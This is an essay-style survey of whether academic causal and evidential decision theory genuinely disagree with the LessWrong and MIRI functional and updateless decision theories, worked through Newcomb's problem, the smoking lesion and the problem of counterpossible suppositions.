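# Academic Decision Theory and the LessWrong Decision Theories: Real Disagreement or Different Framing?

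## The theories, the two communities and what would count as a real disagreement

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what her acts will lead to. Philosophers who work on its foundations mostly defend one of two views. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would have the highest expected utility if she learned she had chosen it. Since 2009, a separate literature has grown on LessWrong, a web forum, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation in California. Writers there developed timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, which few academics accept.

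The two groups give opposite advice in several well-known puzzles. This could be because they disagree, because they use a word differently, or because they are answering different questions. To find out which, we need to state the theories exactly and then go through the puzzles one by one.

### One formula, three probabilities

All the theories start from expected utility. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she had fun instead. Failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she had fun. She reasons that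 not studying is better whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8), so she decides not to study. But she forgets that studying changes her chances of passing. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

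Write A for an act, S for a state of the world (here, passing or failing) and U for utility. The general formula is then

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

where Σ means adding up the products for all the states. The parties to this dispute accept the sum and argue about the "if". The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, lines up EDT, CDT and functional decision theory (FDT) by writing a different probability term for each:

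- EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)
- CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S ∖ A) × U(A and S)
- FDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S † A) × U(A and S)

P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A, which is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. It reflects how far A is evidence for S, whatever connects the two.

P(S ∖ A) is the probability that S would come about if the agent did A, judged by what she can influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. One toss that lands heads is evidence that the next will too, but does not cause it to. Causal decision theorists want deliberation to consider only what an act would cause. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) writes that agents should promote good outcomes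 even when doing so is a sign of bad ones they do not cause.

Schwarz imagines someone who believes the old tobacco-industry story that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Her utilities are 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for smoking with cancer and −10 for cancer without smoking. She thinks cancer is 80% likely if she smokes and 20% likely if she does not. With these conditional probabilities, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so under EDT she should abstain. With causal probabilities, the chance of cancer is the same number p whether or not she smokes. The expected utility is then 1 − 10p for smoking and −10p for abstaining, so under CDT she should smoke, because smoking adds 1 whether or not she gets cancer. Defenders of EDT reply that a smoker already feels the desire, that the desire is the evidence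 for the gene, and that lighting the cigarette adds no further evidence. If so, she should smoke under EDT too. But this "tickle defence" works only for agents who know their own desires and act on them, and not every agent does.

In FDT, P(S † A) is the probability that S would be the case if the agent's decision function gave the output A. A decision function is the mapping from situations to choices that an agent carries out, somewhat as a calculator carries out addition. Supposing a different output changes only the things linked to it by what *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calls subjunctive dependence. Two systems are linked in this way when the same function fixes the behaviour of both, whether or not one causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees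 7336 on one can be fairly sure of the other, though no signal passes between them. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else had it displayed something else.

A causal graph, in which each variable is a point and arrows run from causes to effects, shows how this changes the calculation. A CDT agent evaluates an act by setting the point for "my act" directly and recalculating only what lies downstream. Yudkowsky and Soares take this operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A forecast made yesterday is not downstream of today's act, so it doesn't change. An FDT agent performs the same operation on a different point, the output of her decision function.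 Arrows run from that point to her act and to any forecast that a predictor made by modelling her, so the forecast changes with the act. The cancer gene doesn't result from anyone modelling her, so it doesn't change, and she smokes.

In most decisions, the three probabilities are the same. If an act is correlated with outcomes only because it causes them, as studying is with passing, all three theories recommend the same choice. The probabilities differ when something else links the act to the outcome, such as a common cause or a predictor.

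MacAskill's comparison omits another difference, which appears in Yudkowsky and Soares's equations. When a CDT agent observes something, she conditions on it and drops the states it rules out. An FDT agent uses the observation to identify which output of her decision function she is choosing, the one for *that input*, and still counts situations in which she would have seen something else. An FDT agent who can see that a box is full may therefore still weigh what her choice implies about whether it would have been full. Most of the FDT verdicts that philosophers find hardest to accept come from this feature.

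The † is also a problem, because what a function outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact, so to suppose a different output is to suppose something impossible, a "counterpossible". Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions. Their equation takes the graph of dependencies as given, and they consider how to construct it perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), doubts that such a supposition yields a probability function, since an agent who stays certain of basic arithmetic is also committed to everything that follows from it, including the falsehood of what she is supposing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. That answer helps an agent who is still deliberating and does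 not yet know her own output more than it helps a theorist who has worked out the output and wants to say what would have followed from another one. The FDT formula therefore has a weaker foundation than the other two. Even so, critics and defenders mostly agree on what the theory is *meant* to imply in the standard puzzles, which is enough to compare verdicts.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule that an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior, even after she has made observations. A policy assigns an act to each observation she might make, and her prior is the set of probabilities she held before observing anything.

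### How the two literatures arose

The philosophers' argument dates from 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. Nozick presented the problem as a clash between two plausible principles: maximise expected utility, and never choose an act when another is better in every state of the world. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested that the clash disappears if expected utility is calculated from the probabilities of conditionals, such as "if I were to do A, S would obtain", instead of conditional probabilities. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this idea in 1978 and drew the distinction between causal and evidential decision theory. In Lewis's own version, published in 1981, the agent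 assigns probabilities to hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her present acts, and uses them to average the utility of each act across the hypotheses. In 1999 James Joyce proved a representation theorem general enough to cover both theories. It derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs.

The standard formulation of evidential decision theory is Richard Jeffrey's, from a 1965 book that he revised in 1983. Jeffrey preferred to leave out causal notions to keep the theory simple. Arif Ahmed has been the theory's main recent champion, and he published a book of objections to CDT in 2014.

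Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the founding of LessWrong by Eliezer Yudkowsky to February 2009. Regulars there were soon discussing a timeless decision theory (TDT) that Yudkowsky had not yet published. In August Wei Dai, tired of waiting, posted an alternative, which was the origin of updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, begins by asking readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. Dai remarks that the answer cannot be "run S", because the question is what S should be. He treats the universe as a program that calls S, perhaps in many places, and has the algorithm choose the output whose logical consequences for that program it most prefers. In this version the algorithm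 chooses an output for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formally sets out a revision in which the algorithm works out the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at any input, then returns the output which that mapping assigns to the input it receives.

Yudkowsky's account of TDT followed in 2010. A TDT agent considers the logical connections between her choice and other people's predictions, but she still chooses an act given what she knows, whereas a UDT agent chooses a whole policy. The FDT paper came out of MIRI in 2017. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) described FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, a writer on the LessWrong side, says he understood FDT as an umbrella term for the whole family, partly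 vague by design, and thinks UDT is the more concrete statement of what matters. In a footnote to the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer to formulate the theory in terms of policies, though the paper uses acts.

Academic philosophers have argued among themselves over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years with, in Schwarz's words, "no consensus in sight", so they don't form a single camp opposed to LessWrong. Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich, and Caspar Hare with Brian Hedden have argued in print for taking one box. Ellery Eells held that EDT, properly understood, leads to taking both boxes. Others accept neither EDT nor CDT. Ralph Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, for example, proposes a third theory that stays close to CDT but avoids some counterexamples to it. The two communities also overlap. Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and a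 version of his paper with Soares appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares name David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham among those who had explored similar ideas.

Which theories agree also varies from problem to problem. In Newcomb's problem, EDT and FDT agents leave the thousand dollars and a CDT agent takes it. In the smoking case, CDT and FDT agents smoke, while an EDT agent abstains if the tickle defence fails. When the agent can see what the predictor has already done, CDT and EDT agents generally act alike and the FDT agent acts differently. The description "academics against LessWrong" fits these last cases best, and they are also where FDT is hardest to defend.

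### Three ways to disagree, and a test

A disagreement is only a difference in wording if it disappears when one side's terms are translated into the other's. For example, if an English visitor says the dentist is on the first floor and an American colleague insists it is on the second, both mean the floor one flight of stairs up.

Two sides differ in question when each would accept the other's answers if it took up the other's question, but they disagree about which question to take up. Suppose two motoring journalists choose different cars of the year, one judging by running costs over ten years and the other by handling on wet roads. Each accepts the other's figures, but they disagree about what the prize is for. This disagreement is more than verbal, and it can matter a good deal, especially if people buy cars because of the prize. The corresponding disagreement in decision theory is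 about what the word "rational" is for.

A difference in answer is the straightforward kind of disagreement. If two travellers argue about whether the next train stops at Reading, and both mean the same train and the same town, one of them is wrong.

Each of these readings of the dispute about FDT has some support in the literature. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post of July 2026, recasts the LessWrong theories as cooperation with one's past self and claims that the recommendations come out exactly the same. If so, at least part of the dispute is about wording. Schwarz considers another way to reduce it to wording, on which FDT is simply CDT with an unusual view of what would happen if the agent did A. He rejects this because an FDT agent sometimes values an act because of what happens in situations where she never performs it. For example, refusing to pay a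 blackmailer is supposed to be good because people who refuse tend not to be blackmailed. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which method of deciding would serve an agent best over her lifetime. On that reading, FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, which are theories of which acts are right, so the two sides are answering different questions. Yet when Schwarz considers someone who is already being blackmailed and can escape ruin by paying a dollar, he says she would be insane not to pay, and he takes Yudkowsky and Soares to say she would be irrational to pay. Here the two sides seem to disagree about the same question.

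We can decide between these readings in a given case by fixing two things and then looking again at the verdicts. The first is *what the theorist is assessing*. MacAskill lists some of the possibilities (acts, characters, motives, dispositions, sets of rules) and borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, and a decision procedure, the method an agent actually uses. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who develops her pieces and keeps her queen at home early on. The second is *the standpoint*, meaning whether the theorist uses what the agent knew beforehand or what she knows now, whether the assessment covers this choice or a whole life, and whether it includes situations she turns out not to be in. Joyce wrote in 1999 that rival decision theories are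 best seen as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", and Yudkowsky and Soares quote him with approval.

If the verdicts agree once both things are fixed, the two sides differed in wording or in the question they were answering. The difference was in wording if translation leaves nothing to argue about, as with the visitor and his colleague, and in the question if something remains, as the prize does for the journalists. If the verdicts still conflict, the two sides disagree about the answer.

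The test assumes that each side can make sense of the other's question, which is a weakness. Suppose we ask both sides to assess an agent's physical act, given everything she now sees. A CDT theorist finds that question clear. A functional decision theorist may object that nobody chooses a physical act in isolation, because the agent chooses the output of a function and the act follows from it. If we ask them to assess the output instead, the CDT theorist may object that the agent controls only what her own body does. When the two sides cannot agree on what to assess, they probably disagree about what the agent is.

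### What the agent might be

Writers on both sides have identified the agent with at least four different things, often without remarking on it.

Academic work usually considers the person at the moment of choice. Lewis's hypotheses concern an agent at a time and what depends on her present acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy represents an act by a possible world centred on the agent at the time and place of her decision. It describes a common view on which she can adopt only the options now under her direct control. On this view, a sequence of choices is not such an option, because she has to make each choice when its time comes. The sequence is rational if the choices in it are.

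One can also evaluate a person over a lifetime. Schwarz does this when he asks which decision rule an engineer would choose to build an agent that gets the most utility over its whole life. The evaluation then includes effects that no single choice produces, such as how rarely blackmailers approach people with a reputation for refusing.

Soares and Levinstein write that functional decision theorists think of agents as "instantiations of a particular decision algorithm". On this view, the agent is, or at least acts as, the decision function, which may run in several places at once, such as her own head, a copy of her, or a predictor's model. Schwarz points out that when an FDT agent considers a different choice, she supposes that everyone who follows FDT in the same situation makes that choice too. In one of his examples, this includes her own father. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are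 agnostic about whether functions exist as objects in their own right, and that they speak of them to keep the exposition simple.

The last candidate is the policy across possible situations. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose mapping from observations to actions is best according to its prior beliefs. A policy also covers what the agent would have done had she seen something else, so the evaluation includes situations that never arise. A 2010 post, *Another attempt to explain UDT*, illustrates this attitude with someone who wakes without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. The post says "You're all your copies at once," so she may act as though there were no fact about which day it is until she finds out.

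## What a choice changes in Newcomb's problem

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor that is right 99% of the time predicted her choice. It put the million in box B if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this and wants as much money as she can get.

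| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent uses the ordinary conditional probabilities. If she learned that she had taken box B alone, she would be 99% confident that it was full, so one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both, she would be 99% confident that box B was empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, but this must be a slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000.)

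The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. If its accuracy is q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000. The two are equal when q is 0.5005, so an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. This accuracy must hold separately for one-boxers and two-boxers. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor can be right 99% of the time by always leaving box B empty. Taking one box is then no evidence that box B contains the million, so an EDT agent takes both.

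A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in box B. If p is her credence that it is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. She can work out that she will take both boxes, infer that the predictor worked this out too, and expect box B to be empty. She still takes both, because taking only an empty box B would get her nothing.

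An FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, if the predictor modelled her decision function. When she supposes that the function outputs "one box", she supposes both that she takes one box and that the predictor forecast this.

Once she is nearly sure that she will take one box, she is also about 99% sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't give her a reason to switch at the last moment and take the extra $1,000 too. To consider taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function giving the other output, and in that scenario box B is probably empty. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her choice changing while the forecast of it stays the same, but she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

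They reply similarly to the argument from dominance, which is that two-boxing pays more in each column of the table. To compare two entries in one column, we have to suppose that her act changes and the contents of the box do not. A CDT agent makes that supposition and an FDT agent rejects it. The argument from dominance therefore restates CDT's way of evaluating acts and gives it no independent support.

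### Predictors that read a gene or a passport

FDT's recommendation to take one box depends on the predictor having modelled the agent's decision function. Suppose that half of all people carry a certain gene, that 99% of carriers take both boxes and that 99% of non-carriers take one. The predictor runs a blood test, leaves box B empty for carriers and fills it for everyone else. An agent who does not know whether she has the gene faces the same conditional probabilities as before. If she follows EDT, she takes one box for an expected $990,000, and if she follows CDT, she still takes both. But an FDT agent now takes both as well, because the predictor did not use a model of her decision function to decide whether to fill box B. If the function had given a different output, she would still have had the same gene, and the box would have had the same contents.

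MacAskill makes this an objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, on the agent's past behaviour, or on having painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it behind. Most ways of predicting better than chance are like these, so an FDT agent will take both boxes in most Newcomb problems. Yet the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason to adopt FDT. Demski suggested to MacAskill that functional decision theorists could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction.

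His examples are weaker than this suggests. People usually know their nationality. If a Scot knows that the predictor went by nationality alone, she already knows that box B is probably full, and she learns nothing more about it by taking one box. An EDT agent would therefore take both boxes too. The same is true if the predictor used past behaviour that she remembers. EDT and FDT recommend different choices only if the predictor used something about her that she doesn't know and that her choice would reveal, such as the gene.

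A causal decision theorist can also accept a reason to treat the gene differently from the model. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent who can bind herself in advance. She will commit to one-boxing before a predictor models her, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. But she has no reason to make the same commitment before a blood test, since it won't change the result.

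Yudkowsky and Soares apply this test to the smoking case from the previous section, which they call the smoking lesion. In their version, a lesion replaces the cancer gene and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer that only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent makes the same calculation as in Newcomb's problem, with "smoke" replacing "take both boxes" and "cancer" replacing "empty", so she abstains. Only the FDT agent both takes one box and smokes, the combination that Yudkowsky and Soares say gets an agent the most.

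Evidentialists reply with the tickle defence, which says that the agent's craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, so smoking gives her no more. Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede this. To make the puzzle work, they have to give the agent one of two utility functions, depending on whether she has the lesion, and stipulate that she can't tell which one she has. They add that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

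Eells used this reply to argue that an EDT agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem too, so an evidentialist who wants the million has to explain why it doesn't apply there. His reasoning was that any hidden common cause of the forecast and the agent's act affects the act only through her beliefs and desires. Since she knows those, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast. The argument works if she also knows what her beliefs and desires will lead her to do. But someone who is still deliberating may know what she wants without knowing what she will conclude. If the predictor has modelled her deliberation to its end, her conclusion still gives her evidence about what is in box B. An evidentialist can therefore defend both smoking and taking one box, on the grounds that she can detect a craving before she decides, but learns her decision only by making it.

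Newcomb's problem is therefore a poor place to look for the fault in EDT. David Lewis complained that evidential decision theorists recommend managing the news, like an ostrich. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that he was right about EDT but chose the wrong case to show it, because theories with quite different foundations also recommend one-boxing there. Their examples are FDT and Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act.

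| What the million depends on | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of her decision function | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| A gene she doesn't know about | One box, unless she knows the motives it works through | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Her nationality, which she knows | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| A lesion that makes people love smoking | Abstain, unless she knows her own motives | Smoke | Smoke |

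### "If I took one box"

The FDT paper provides some basis for the suggestion that FDT is simply CDT with an unusual view of what would happen if the agent acted. Schwarz observes that for much of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares write as though they merely hold that if the agent took one box, she would get a million. He says that on that reading, they should present FDT as a special case of CDT.

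They would then need an argument about what "if" means. Suppose box B is an ordinary box that is in fact empty, and nothing the agent does affects its contents. Schwarz thinks the natural thing to say in English is that if she took only box B, she would get an empty box. How well one-boxers do over the long run has no bearing on what that sentence means. He allows that when the predictor is very reliable, the sentence also has a "backtracking" reading, which Terry Horgan pointed out. On that reading, we first ask what would have had to be different for her to take only box B, and the answer includes the forecast.

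Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares ask a different question: what would be the case if *FDT* gave the output "one box"? Schwarz accuses them of switching between the two questions. This matters little in the opaque-box problem, since an agent whose function outputs "one box" takes one box. But the answers differ in the earlier blackmail case, so he advises them to drop the claims about what would happen if the agent acted and state the theory entirely in terms of the function's output.

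Even in the opaque-box problem, settling the meaning of "if" wouldn't end the dispute. A causal decision theorist can agree that, on Horgan's reading, she would have got a million if she had taken one box, and a functional decision theorist can agree that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more when the contents are held fixed. They would still disagree about which reading should guide the choice, so the dispute isn't only about wording.

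A causal graph can make the remaining difference precise. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give every variable in a decision problem a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first one behaves. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the rule to her act and also from the rule to the way the predictor makes the forecast. From there an arrow runs to the forecast itself, and both the forecast and the act have arrows to the payoff. Write D for the act, R for the rule, U for utility and E for the expected value. The notation "do" marks Pearl's operation of setting a variable directly. The three theories are then:

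- EDT: E[U | D = d]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d)]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

An EDT agent conditions on her act, which gives her evidence about her rule and therefore about the forecast. A CDT agent sets her act from outside, which removes the arrow from her rule to her act in the causal graph, so the act gives her no evidence about the forecast. An FDT agent sets the rule, and both the act and the forecast follow from it.

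MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and she uses a "logical" notion of causation, on which changing a function changes it wherever it runs. In Newcomb's problem, only the first change is needed for one-boxing. The predictor studied the agent, so her rule caused the forecast in the ordinary physical sense. A theory that evaluates rules but keeps physical causation, which they call updateless CDT, therefore also yields one-boxing. Logical causation is needed only when the agent's rule does not physically cause the other party's behaviour, as with a copy built from the same code. Of the six theories they compare, ordinary CDT is the only one on which she should take both boxes.

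They also explain how to estimate the causal quantities by experiment. For the CDT formula, an experimenter waits until the predictor has filled the boxes, then randomly tells each participant which boxes to take, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Participants told to take both will average $1,000 more than those told to take one. For the version that evaluates rules, the experimenter randomly gives each participant a rule before the predictor studies them. With a 99% accurate predictor, participants given the one-boxing rule will average $990,000 and the others $11,000. Causal and functional decision theorists can both accept these results.

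Causal and functional decision theorists dispute which experiment resembles the position of someone standing in front of the boxes. The causal decision theorist says the first does, because the predictor has already acted and only the agent's act is still open. The functional decision theorist says the second does, because the agent is settling what her rule outputs and the predictor worked from that same rule. They agree on how to assess an act when the contents of the boxes are fixed, and on how to assess a rule when the forecast depends on it. By the test set out earlier, they are answering different questions, and this difference persists because they disagree about what is up to the agent.

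### A causal case for one box

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to justify one-boxing within CDT. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but he came to see the standard excuse for missing the million, that the predictor rewards irrationality, as self-pitying. He starts by distinguishing an act from the decision that causes it, a distinction the usual graphs omit. He uses "decision" to mean the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention.

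He introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending to drink, at noon the next day, a toxin that will make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and she gets the money whether or not she goes on to drink. If she leaves the decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink, and because she knows this, she cannot form the intention. But she can decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider. Her decision then causes both the scanner's reading and her drinking. The $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, so she should decide to drink.

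Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same structure. The agent's decision to take one box causes both the forecast and the act, so it is rational to decide on one box. Removing the decision from the graph leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier forecast. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow". It is a trace of the removed common cause and does not represent backward causation.

He does not think every correlation should affect the choice. Like other causal decision theorists, he says that if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, a person with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route that didn't involve smoking, then he thinks a rational person shouldn't have the desire, and so shouldn't smoke. In his view, Newcomb's problem resembles the second case because the agent's own decision produces the forecast.

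In the usual story, the agent first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, after the prediction has been made, so it is hard to see how her decision could have influenced the predictor. Spohn answers that she was committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation reveals the commitment to her. He compares this to her belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which she held before anyone asked. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The weakness is serious because she has plenty of evidence for her belief about bears, whereas the commitment is supposed to exist because one-boxing is rational, which is the point in dispute.

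*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also ends with one-boxing, but its argument adds non-causal knowledge to the causal model.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, interprets Spohn as proposing that everyone should bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, even if they never expect to meet a predictor. Schwarz has some sympathy with the idea that an ideally rational agent could bind herself. But an agent who had done so would be carrying out a plan in front of the boxes, not making a decision. He therefore holds that a rational agent might *end up* taking one box, but could not rationally *decide* to do so there.

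It is also not obvious that the agent should commit herself before she knows which problem she will face. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone sensibly takes both boxes here, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, since the demon rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. The case is still an objection to Spohn's view, because his agent has to commit before she knows which problem is coming.

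Functional decision theorists sometimes offer another causal argument for one-boxing. If the predictor works by running a detailed simulation of the agent, she may be unable to tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to fill the real box. Suppose she values the real person's winnings as her own. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is not, so even a CDT agent should take one box if her credence in being the simulation exceeds one in 1,001. This argument works only for predictors that simulate people in enough detail to leave them in doubt, and only for agents who care about more than what happens to themselves.

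### Whose suppositions are impossible?

An FDT agent supposes that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. Schwarz sets out the most direct objection in his report on the FDT paper. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, for example that there is a largest prime. They then accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and in standard logic *everything* follows from a contradiction. If an FDT agent reasons this way, she must accept that if FDT's output were "two boxes", box B would be empty, but also that it would contain a million and that it would contain a round square, so she can't compare her options on that basis.

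She might instead imagine the *closest* world in which the mathematics is different. MacAskill doubts that this would help, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. A world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might have no atoms, and therefore no boxes with money in them.

It is also unclear which false supposition the agent should make. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, lists several ways for that sum to come out wrong. Addition might behave normally except for this pair of numbers, the numeral "1048" might name a different number, or the digits after the equals sign might be in base 16. Similarly, if FDT's output were "two boxes", the function might differ on this input alone or on every input. Schwarz shows that unless we can hold the function's other outputs fixed, an FDT agent may favour an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

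The post tentatively proposes solving this by discarding every supposition from which anything at all can be proved. Only the output that FDT really gives would remain, and that would be the recommendation. But FDT is supposed to work out its output by comparing the options. If only one remains, there is nothing to compare it with, and something else must already have determined which one it is. In 2026 the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argued that nobody can ever define these suppositions properly. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply that defends FDT's verdicts, leaves this objection to people who know the research on logical counterfactuals.

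Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents are the ones who imagine the impossible. Suppose a CDT agent faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. She says that if she had taken one box, she would have left with nothing. So she imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake about her own choice. They say that she also imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048, even though the sum is still 7336.

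Schwarz denies that CDT requires us to imagine an agent's decision function giving one output while her hand does something else. When we ask what would happen if she took one box, he says, we naturally imagine that her decision function outputs "one box" too. He adds that Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms all formulated versions of CDT that require no impossible suppositions.

A functional decision theorist can press the point by asking how that very function can output "one box" today if the predictor ran it yesterday and it output "two boxes". A causal decision theorist's best answer is that which function a person carries out is a contingent fact. In the imagined scenario, the person differs slightly from the agent the predictor studied, so the forecast is wrong. This involves no mathematical contradiction, though it is unlikely if the predictor is good and contradicts the story if the predictor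 is perfect.

Both sides can imagine the agent choosing otherwise, but they hold different things fixed. The causal decision theorist keeps mathematics and the past as they are and lets the agent depart from her function. Yudkowsky and Soares identify her with her function and suppose that its output is different, which is mathematically impossible. Schwarz asks why they insist on this, when she could simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. That supposition is contingent, since such people exist. It would be enough in Newcomb's problem, because if she had been that kind of agent when the predictor studied her, the predictor would probably have filled the box. MacDermott and colleagues assign this calculation to updateless CDT. The objection to counterpossibles therefore counts against the official formulation of FDT, but not against its verdict when the box is opaque.

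### Small changes in the predictor

An FDT agent takes both boxes when a gene determines the contents and one box when a predictor models her. MacAskill objects that no sharp line separates the two cases. In his example, a physical process makes people inclined to take one box and also, by some blind mechanism, puts money in that box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. If someone instead inspects the process, sees what it will lead the agent to do, and puts the money in by hand, the agent presumably takes only one. MacAskill then considers versions in which this person understands less and less of what they are doing, and others in which the process itself gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point in either series, a tiny physical change will switch the rational choice under FDT between one box and two.

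Every theory that maximises expected utility has points at which the best act changes, so a switch is not a problem in itself. An EDT agent switches to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. Suppose an FDT agent gives probability r to the hypothesis that the forecast follows the output of her function, and believes that otherwise the contents of box B do not depend on that output. One-boxing gains her an expected r × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000. She switches to one-boxing when r passes 0.1%, the point at which the two options are worth the same to her.

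MacAskill can restore the difficulty by supposing that the FDT agent knows every physical detail and that the correlation is 99% throughout the series. Just before the line, she considers one-boxing $1,000 worse than two-boxing, and just after it, $979,000 better. She can avoid this jump only if a process can depend on her function to a *degree*, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory of subjunctive dependence that would supply the degrees.

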